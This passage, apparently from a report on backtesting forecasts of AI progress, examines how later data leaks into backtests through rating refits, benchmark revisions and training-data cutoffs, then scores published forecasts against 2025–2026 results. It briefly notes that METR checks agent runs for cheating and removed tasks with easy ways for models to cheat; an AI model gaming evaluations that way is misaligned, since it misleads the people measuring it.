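Under the new method, the organisers estimate all the ratings *R* at once from the full history of votes, regardless of the order of the votes. This gives more stable ratings, but a vote cast today can change the rating of a model released last year.

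Suppose voters are evenly split between models A and B, so the two have equal ratings. Model C is then added and wins 60% of its contests with A and 75% of those with B. If each pair has the same number of votes, refitting the ratings puts A about 36 points above B, even though no one has voted between those two again.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which version of a model a rating is assigned to. LMSYS had combined votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When it separated them in December, the March version had an Elo rating of 1201 and the June version about 1152. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, had 1217. The highest Elo rating therefore rose by 16 points in eight months if the series starts with the March version, but by about 65 if a tester assigns the June version's rating to GPT-4's original release date. Part of the gap between the March and June versions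 may be an artefact, because the March version had left the Arena in June and had not faced the models added later.

LMArena has repeatedly changed how it counts votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened its duplicate filter, which removes about 10% of all votes, and began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. In October it narrowed the coding category and applied the new rule to old votes.

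Pimpale and colleagues recomputed PC-1 in each window of their 38-model backtest, but they don't report doing the same for Elo, and their published data give one rating per model. If they used those ratings at every origin, votes cast after the origin affected the ratings in the training set. Adding the same number of points to every rating would do no harm, because the fitted line and sigmoid would adjust, but changes in the models' relative positions matter. Later ratings also rest on more votes, so they contain less noise than the ratings a forecaster would have had. This may make the methods that use Elo look slightly better than they were.

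### Indices re-estimated on all the data

Epoch AI also fits the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) jointly to all its data, and explains that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed. If results from next year's models show that a benchmark is 3 points harder than earlier results suggested, an old model whose estimate depends mainly on that benchmark will gain nearly 3 points.

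Some later information, such as the units of the index, is harmless. The units depend on GPT-5, which didn't exist before August 2025 and whose score Epoch AI fixes at 150. Changing the units rescales the forecasts and the outcomes equally, so a straight-line forecast made from June 2024 is still wrong by the same number of months of progress. But revisions that raise some models' scores and lower others can change the slope of the line.

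### Old models on new tests

The first two forecast origins in the 38-model backtest are in January and April 2024, before Hugging Face's leaderboard had the six benchmarks. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, 2024) introduced them to the leaderboard on 26 June 2024, and Hugging Face then ran older models on them. The third origin is in the same month. MMLU-Pro, one of the six, was itself new, since the paper that introduced it also dates from June 2024.

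A forecaster in January 2024 could have fitted a line from release date to Elo, because the Arena had already rated more than 40 models. But the leaderboard scores needed to predict a benchmark score from Elo did not exist yet. The scores needed for PC-1 and the one-step methods did not exist either, so nobody could have used any of the six methods in January as the backtest does.

Scoring older models on a newer test is a fairly mild form of hindsight. An open model's weights don't change, so a test run in June shows what the model could already do in January. But the choice of test depends on what happened in between. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on three of the old benchmarks (HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC), and that some newer models had probably trained on material from two others. Hugging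 Face chose replacements that were still hard. A forecaster in January would have used the old tests, where the leading models were close to the ceiling and a fitted S-curve is of little use.

Testing old models on new benchmarks can also distort a trend. Only models finished after a benchmark was published can have trained on its questions. If some of them did, their scores are too high compared with those of earlier models, and the fitted slope is too steep.

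### Corrected marks

Hugging Face had corrected its leaderboard's MATH scores at least once before it regraded the benchmark in February 2025. In the discussion *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the leaderboard's team said they had updated all the MATH scores after Meta helped them find a fault in how the grading program read answers. They had corrected the results files but overlooked the detailed ones, so two public records of the same test run disagreed.

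In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked the Hugging Face team to reconsider Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's very low score (*Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). The team declined because it wanted models to follow the answer format in the examples, but it reversed that decision with the February 2025 regrading.

When a benchmark score is later corrected, the training set in a backtest should still contain the score that was public at the forecast origin, even if it was wrong. The score to use for the outcome depends on what was being forecast. The first published score is the fair comparison for a forecast of what the leaderboard would show, while the corrected score is better for a forecast of mathematical ability. The tester should decide which to use before calculating any errors, because otherwise the choice can be made to favour a method.

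### Late scores and better software

LMArena added Gemini 3 Pro to its leaderboard on 18 November 2025. METR added the model to its page of time horizons 77 days later, on 3 February 2026. A backtest that dates scores by model release would include METR's figure at a forecast origin of 1 January 2026, before METR had published it. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because it often has to restart runs and check them for cheating. If a forecaster's newest score is for a model released 77 days earlier, a forecast one year ahead has to extend the trend by more than 14 months.

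The first published score may also differ from the one that ends up in a dataset. Anthropic reported 65% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the gap to different settings.

Agent scores can also include later improvements, because developers keep improving the software around a model after its release. Suppose a model comes out in June and completes 35% of a set of tasks. In December, someone builds a better agent around the same model and reaches 50%. A table that lists each model's best score by release date now shows 50% for June. A backtest that uses this table with an origin in July starts from a score 15 points higher than the one available at the time, and it counts progress from the second half of the year as progress from the first half.

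New software doesn't always raise scores. METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR reran the same tasks in both, the time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 94 to 78 for o3. The margins of error are much wider than these differences, and METR attributes only a small part of its January 2026 revision to the new system.

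### METR's change of tasks

The revision, which also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, came mainly from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removed or edited tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways for models to cheat.

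The new tasks lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the agent software, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

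By 17 April 2025, the day after METR added o3, four of the models that METR lists under both versions had been released: two GPT-4 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The table shows forecasts as of that date, made by extending a straight line through the logarithms of these models' time horizons to the release dates of two later models. All values are in minutes.

| Versions used | GPT-5, forecast | GPT-5, measured | Claude Opus 4.5, forecast | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
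|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for everything | 117 | 138 | 176 | 289 |
| 1.1 for everything | 151 | 214 | 255 | 320 |
| 1.0 for the forecast, 1.1 for the outcome | 117 | 214 | 176 | 320 |

In a backtest on the revised data, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is too low by a factor of 1.26. A forecaster in April 2025 had only the old data, and their forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.64 on the old tasks or 1.82 on the new ones. But for GPT-5, the error is larger with the revised data throughout than with the old data throughout (1.42 against 1.18), so a revision doesn't always make a method look better.

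Even the version 1.0 figures in this table may differ from those available in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues gave o3 a time horizon of 110 minutes, while METR's comparison from January 2026 lists 94 minutes under version 1.0.

Costa measured how the scale changed, as part of an audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026. For seven models with both values, Costa fitted the line

$$\log_2 h_{1.1}=a+b\log_2 h_{1.0}$$

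and estimated *b* at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If *b* were 1, every time horizon would have changed by the same factor, and a tester could convert old values to new ones with a single multiplication. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose time horizon was eight times another's on the old tasks has one about twelve times as long on the new tasks.

Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 models. The fit also treats the old values as exact, and errors in them tend to make the estimated slope too low. The seven pairs that METR listed in January give a slope of 1.26 by the same method. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its own curve fitting, which might explain the difference.

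The audit also shows that there is little data for testing forecasts of time horizon from training compute. Of Costa's 62 models, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. An expanding window that starts with four of those seven produces only three forecasts.

Costa selected the 62 models for this audit and doesn't present them as a complete list, naming four releases that were left out. The audit covers only public evidence, so developers may have fuller records. Costa used only version 1.1 of METR's time horizons and found no version 1.1 results for the 35 open models. METR had measured open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in 2025 under version 1.0, so including those results might increase the number of models with both time horizon and training compute data.

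### Selection by people who know what happened

A dataset can reflect later knowledge even if every score in it is correctly dated. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. When a benchmark first appears, nobody knows whether it will become widely used or how soon models will reach its ceiling. Benchmarks that models solved almost at once, or that attracted little interest, are less likely to be included. Leaving them out can remove some of the sudden jumps and flat stretches that are hardest to forecast.

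The choice of models has a similar effect. Epoch AI's staff, in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explain that they prioritise frontier models and cover smaller ones less consistently. Hugging Face picked some models by hand and used votes to decide which others to test first. Each of the 38 models needed both leaderboard scores and an Arena rating, which favours well-known models. If disappointing releases go untested, a backtest compares its forecasts mostly with the results of successful releases, and methods that predict rapid progress look more accurate than they are.

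Developers can test several versions of a model privately on LMArena and release the one that scores highest. Its first public rating tends to be too high, because the winner was partly lucky. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 such tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. A backtest that uses the later, more accurate rating leaves out an error that a forecaster at the time would have faced.

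Hindsight also affects the choice of method, because hiding later data from the fitting program doesn't hide it from the program's designers. Pimpale and colleagues published their comparison of six methods in February 2025, when the results of all three test blocks were already public. Epoch AI's use of a separate trend for reasoning models is a clearer case. Testers can reduce the problem by including methods published before the first origin and by reporting every method they tried.

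### When the forecaster is a language model

Researchers also use language models as forecasters, and these are especially hard to backtest. The training data of a model from 2026 contain a lot about the releases of 2024 and 2025, so if a tester asks it to forecast from June 2024, its answer may come from text written after that date.

Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is unreliable. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November 2023. (It might have guessed, since news reports in October had discussed a visit.) Paleka and colleagues suggest treating a model's release date as its cutoff. A backtest of forecasts of AI progress could then use only the few months of releases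 since the model came out.

Web search can also reveal later information, even when the tester restricts results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if the pages are correctly dated, the search engine probably ranks them using later data.

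A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it was included in the test. Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only questions that already have an answer, and one of them is whether any model will score 90% on some benchmark before 2030. The answer must be yes, because "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

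Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}}+w\,Y$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *w* is the strength of the pull. The pull multiplies the squared error by (1 − *w*)². If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. A pull of one half moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error by 75%, to 0.09.

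Training data that includes the outcome improves a language model's forecast most when the outcome was surprising and the data covered it well, as with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The model could therefore appear to do best where forecasters using only earlier data did badly.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, because models tend to have more information about the period close to their cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that would count as leakage under the usual check.

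Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One approach looks for a jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since without leakage, accuracy should change gradually. Another compares the model with one whose training ended before the events in question. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that looked suspicious on the usual check. These methods could have missed small amounts, but the result suggests that a suspicious gap alone does not justify discarding a backtest.

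To control what a model can look up, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a fixed collection of 15 million documents to go with 1,417 questions about past events. Every model can search the same documents offline. The tester still has to deal with what was in the model's training data.

### Recording what was known and when

Many of these problems arise because a dataset has only one date and one value for each model. A dataset for backtesting needs a separate row for every published score, with

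- the exact version of the model and its release date,
- the version of the benchmark and of the grading program,
- the agent software and computing budget,
- who ran the test,
- the date when the score became public,
- the date of any correction, with the old value kept.

Costa's audit records releases, results, revisions and corrections as separate dated events. At each forecast origin, the tester uses only scores that were already public, with the values they had on that day. The tester also has to recalculate ratings and indices from the votes or benchmark results available by then. LMSYS published its code for calculating ratings, so anyone with dated votes can recalculate past Arena ratings.

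This rule, applied strictly, would leave the 38-model backtest with no leaderboard scores at its first two origins. Hugging Face has archived the results from the leaderboard's first version, and a tester could use those for January 2024 instead. A tester could also run the backtest twice where the records allow it, once with the data available at each origin and once with today's data. The difference in error between the two runs shows how much the later information helped.

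Dated snapshots make it much easier to exclude information the forecaster would not have had. METR has published the data for both versions of its time horizons. Where nobody has kept old copies of a leaderboard, a tester can at least start saving one every month. When a benchmark changes, its maintainers should run the old and new versions on a shared set of models that covers the whole range of scores. Open models are useful for this because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

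The code also needs to stay fixed. Hugging Face tied the first version of its leaderboard to one release of the testing software so that all models were tested in the same way. People running later releases got different results from the leaderboard's. A forecaster should likewise save a dated copy of the forecasting code, with the rules for choosing models and benchmarks, and leave it unchanged when the next models come out.

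## Forecasts published in advance and scored later

A published forecast avoids most of these leaks because the forecasters didn't have the later data. However, scoring it requires a long wait, and there are very few outcomes to score. The method that Pimpale and colleagues used for their January 2026 forecasts now has a measured error on real future results as well as on their 38-model backtest.

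### The forecasts for January 2026

The table compares the forecasts with the best scores Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025. The last column shows when the forecast curve would have reached the observed score. These dates are approximate because they come from a straight line in log-odds drawn through the January forecast and the forecast date for reaching the higher threshold.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Observed | Observed minus forecast | Forecast date for the observed score |
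|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points | October 2025 |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | +16 points | July 2026 |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 | mid-2027 |

Progress was two or three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, about seven months ahead on Cybench, and about a year and a half ahead on RE-Bench.

The two percentage misses have an RMSE of 12.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum RE-Bench score of 1.67, and the RE-Bench miss is 24% of that maximum. Counting it as a 24-point miss raises the RMSE to 17.

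The longer horizon could explain the gap, since even on a stable trend the backtest's error would grow to about 14 points over sixteen months. But two errors are far too few to confirm this. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true RMSE would run from 6 to 76 points.

The tasks and testing conditions also differ. The backtest used uniform tests without agents, while the outcomes in the table are the best reported results for agents, whose testers chose their own tools and computing budget.

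The mismatch is worst for RE-Bench. The forecast was for agents that METR had made little effort to tune, while the observed 1.13 is the best known score, Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven tasks. The two missing tasks don't explain the miss. Even if Gemini had scored zero on both, meaning no improvement on the starting code, its average over all seven would still be 0.81. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

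The Cybench result is more reliable. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had reimplemented 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Its score on all 40 would have been between 80% and 82.5%.

The backtest didn't include a simple baseline, but the published forecasts are easy to compare with a forecast of no change. Around the start of 2025, the best known scores were 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench and 0.61 on RE-Bench. A forecast of no change would have been too low by 9.2 points, 47 points and 0.52, respectively. The method's forecasts were closer on all three benchmarks, by a wide margin on Cybench and a modest one on the other two.

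### A fairer test of the low forecast

Comparing the low-elicitation forecast of 54% for SWE-bench Verified with the reported best score of 80.9% would be unfair, because developers tune their agents before reporting such scores.

Two sets of results come closer to what Pimpale and colleagues had in mind. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives every model the same minimal agent, whose only tool is a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, each scored 76.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. SWE-bench's maintainers use the same agent for their "bash only" comparison. The programmer Simon Willison reported their results in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 first at 76.8%.

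The low forecast was therefore about 22 points too low, while the high forecast missed by 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the first half of 2025, reached 54.4% in Vals AI's test more than six months ahead of the forecast.

This test is also imperfect, because Pimpale and colleagues gave their agent more tools but stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). GPT-5.2 averaged 2.09 million tokens per task in Vals AI's runs, so the token limit might have cut some of its attempts short. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 685,000, so the token limit is less likely to have affected its 54.4%.

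Even a "simple" agent changes over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its agent, test environments and token limits in February 2026. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of its minimal agent aren't necessarily comparable.

The most surprising result is that the gap between simple and tuned agents in January 2026 was only about 4 points (76.8% versus 80.9%). Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 33 points. A better set-up had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by almost 30 points, but the newer models depended on the set-up much less. Reasoning models already do some of what an elaborate agent did for earlier models, such as checking their work and trying again.

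### When scores passed 90%

The forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April 2026, so the central date was about a week too early.

This is partly luck, because whether the forecast looks too optimistic depends on when it is scored. The best score rose by only about 9 points between o3's announcement in December 2024 and February 2026, then jumped by 13 points in two months. In January the forecast was 6 points too high. Extended to April, the same curve gives about 91%, nearly 3 points too low.

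Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos Preview. Among models on general release, Claude Fable 5 is arguably the first, with 95% in Vals AI's minimal agent. It was released on 9 June 2026, still well inside the interval. But Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents with a simple set-up to reach 90% in January 2028, about 19 months later.

The date RE-Bench's threshold was passed also fell inside the interval. The forecast date for a score of 1 was December 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that score in November 2025. But the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so only an extraordinary outcome would have fallen outside it.

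### What 421 people expected

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers for similar forecasts around the start of 2025, and 421 people took part. Almost three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | 38-model study | Survey median | Observed, end of 2025 |
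|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath of very difficult mathematics problems. Where the table shows two starting scores, the second dates from after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

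On the first two benchmarks, the survey and the statistical method gave almost the same forecasts and missed in the same direction. Their RMSEs were 15.0 and 12.1 points. The same result surprised both sets of forecasters, so their errors should not count as two independent confirmations that Cybench was hard to predict.

The forecasters' written explanations offer some clues to the Cybench miss. Some forecasters stressed how hard the tasks were but did not extrapolate the trend. Others thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. To forecast a reported score, forecasters have to predict what companies will publish as well as what their models can do.

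The survey did far better on RE-Bench, partly because it asked for the best score anyone would achieve. But the method's forecast of 0.73 looks low even for a lightly tuned agent a year later, since it was only 0.12 above a score Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had.

The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect overall, but it changed a lot during the survey. Before OpenAI announced o3, it was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The overall median was close because it mixed forecasts from two forecast origins, and their errors partly cancelled. The date of an answer also affected people's rankings. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo placed 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th out of the 138 who answered before o3.

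About a third of participants also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, close to the expected 80%. Coverage by benchmark ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld figure may predate a correction that raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.) Because the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, one different result could have changed the average considerably.

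People were well calibrated on benchmarks but much less accurate about revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the intervals contained it.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027 with many dated figures. It forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares this forecast with Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, a gain of only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. Even that slightly overstates progress by mid-2025, since Opus 4.1 came out in August.

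Like the survey and the 38-model study, this published forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified. All three failed to predict the same year of slow progress on that one benchmark. The test's ceiling doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown, because later models scored up to 97% in Vals AI's minimal agent. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed and has estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors, so the last few percentage points are hard to interpret.

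The overall grade for *AI 2027* depends on how the group combines the results. When it averaged within categories first, progress came out at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central than what the models can do. This is reasonable, but the group made the choice after the results were in.

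The score for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the very low 17% grade for research speed-up came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI was already helping, rather than from slower growth. When the group graded the scenario again in mid-2026, it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some others, and put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

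### Forecasts for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest METR time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

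Her original number was close to the trend known at the time. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which extrapolates to a time horizon of about 26 hours at the end of December. Two weeks after her post, METR released its revised tasks. On these, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours and the doubling time was 131 days, so the same calculation gives about 45 hours. The revision moved the trend above her 80th percentile before any new model had arrived.

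The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so this result alone was weak evidence of faster progress. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. She also cited separate examples of agents completing well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

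Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) held up better. She expected 169 by the end of 2026, based on a best score of 154 and recent growth of 15.5 points a year. In Epoch AI's September data, the best score rose from 155.1 in December to 162.5 in June, or 15 points a year. At that pace, it would reach about 171 by the end of December.

Opus 4.6 made the time-horizon forecast look obsolete, but its ECI score of 155.0 didn't set a record. A model that is surprising on one capability metric therefore may not be surprising on another.

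Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, giving about an 80% chance to five easier ones and 20% to five harder ones. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence. AI had clearly solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but it had clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

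Several of these forecasts were hard to score. One harder task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the forecast "beaten in spirit". Another forecast, about the game Slay the Spire 2, had changed slightly in wording. In her January post, the threshold was a win rate comparable to a top player's, and the August version added that the player had 50 hours of practice.

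A panel of experts was more cautious than Cotra. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 for the public. The starting value was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure already exceeded the public's median and had to rise only about another 10% to reach the other two.

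The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, close to METR's long-run trend since 2019. Like an expanding window, a forecast at that rate gives a lot of weight to earlier years, when progress was slower.

The institute's panel had made a similar mistake in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed, then scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

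AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. It asks about the end of 2026, so they can't give it a final score yet.

### What a published forecast proves

A published forecast with fixed wording shows how a method performs when nobody involved knows the outcome. The forecaster can't choose a curve to suit the later data or use scores corrected afterwards. A backtest can imitate these conditions, but readers have to trust that the tester kept to them.

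The error also includes the effects of things that a backtest usually leaves out, such as new agent software and companies' decisions about what to publish. The 22-point miss for simple agents is an example. Every model in the backtest ran the same way, so the backtest couldn't show that the gap between simple and tuned agents was about to close.

The main weakness is the small number of outcomes. The survey covered five benchmarks over a single year, and the benchmark results depended on many of the same new models. If every pair of forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of five errors would be about as uncertain as the average of 1.7 independent ones. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because they are all scored on the same outcomes.

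Feedback is also slow. A backtest can compare two methods in an afternoon, but a year-ahead forecast takes a year to score, by which time the method may be out of date. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, with 169 participants and questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 near-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

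Some questions change or disappear before the forecasts can be scored. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then dropped the category. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The forecast can also be unclear. Pimpale and colleagues give 87% for SWE-bench Verified in their abstract but 85% in their list of contributions.

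Publishing probabilities makes scoring more informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Because the predictions have no stated probabilities, readers can't tell from either figure whether the forecasters were overconfident. Success rates also depend on how safe the predictions are, so someone who predicts only safe things will get a high one.

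### What a longer backtest could have shown

The three agent benchmarks were too new in February 2025 for a year-ahead backtest using only the scores available at each forecast origin. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came out in August 2024, and RE-Bench came out that November. A backtest that long would have required either using older benchmarks or running older models on the new ones.

Backtesting could still have given a useful warning about the trend in general capability. The ECI line fitted in June 2024, extended to the release of OpenAI's o1 on 17 December, gives 129.8. o1 scored 142.7, so the forecast was 12.9 points too low, or about eleven months of progress at the later pace. The ECI didn't exist in February 2025, but Arena ratings did. A backtest that used them for closed models up to the end of 2024 might have shown a similar miss. The backtest on open models stopped in September.

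Such a result would have supported Pimpale and colleagues' warning that their forecasts might be too conservative, and shown roughly how large the error was. It would not have shown whether o1 was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. The ECI line refitted in December 2024, with o1 included, was still 10.1 points too low a year later, or about nine months of progress. This is close to the seven months by which Cybench beat its forecast. The faster trend probably accounts for much of the Cybench miss.

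The slow year on SWE-bench Verified is harder to blame on the method. General capability was rising faster than before, yet the benchmark's best score lagged behind the forecast and then jumped. A longer backtest on several agent benchmarks could have helped set the width of the intervals by showing how often one benchmark departs from the general trend, but it couldn't have predicted which one would fall behind in 2025.

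The forecast for simple agents missed because of a change that had barely begun, the spread of reasoning models. Before then, better agent software could nearly double a model's score, so a backtest on those earlier models would have found that the software mattered a great deal. More years of the same data would only have made the forecast of a large gap look better supported.
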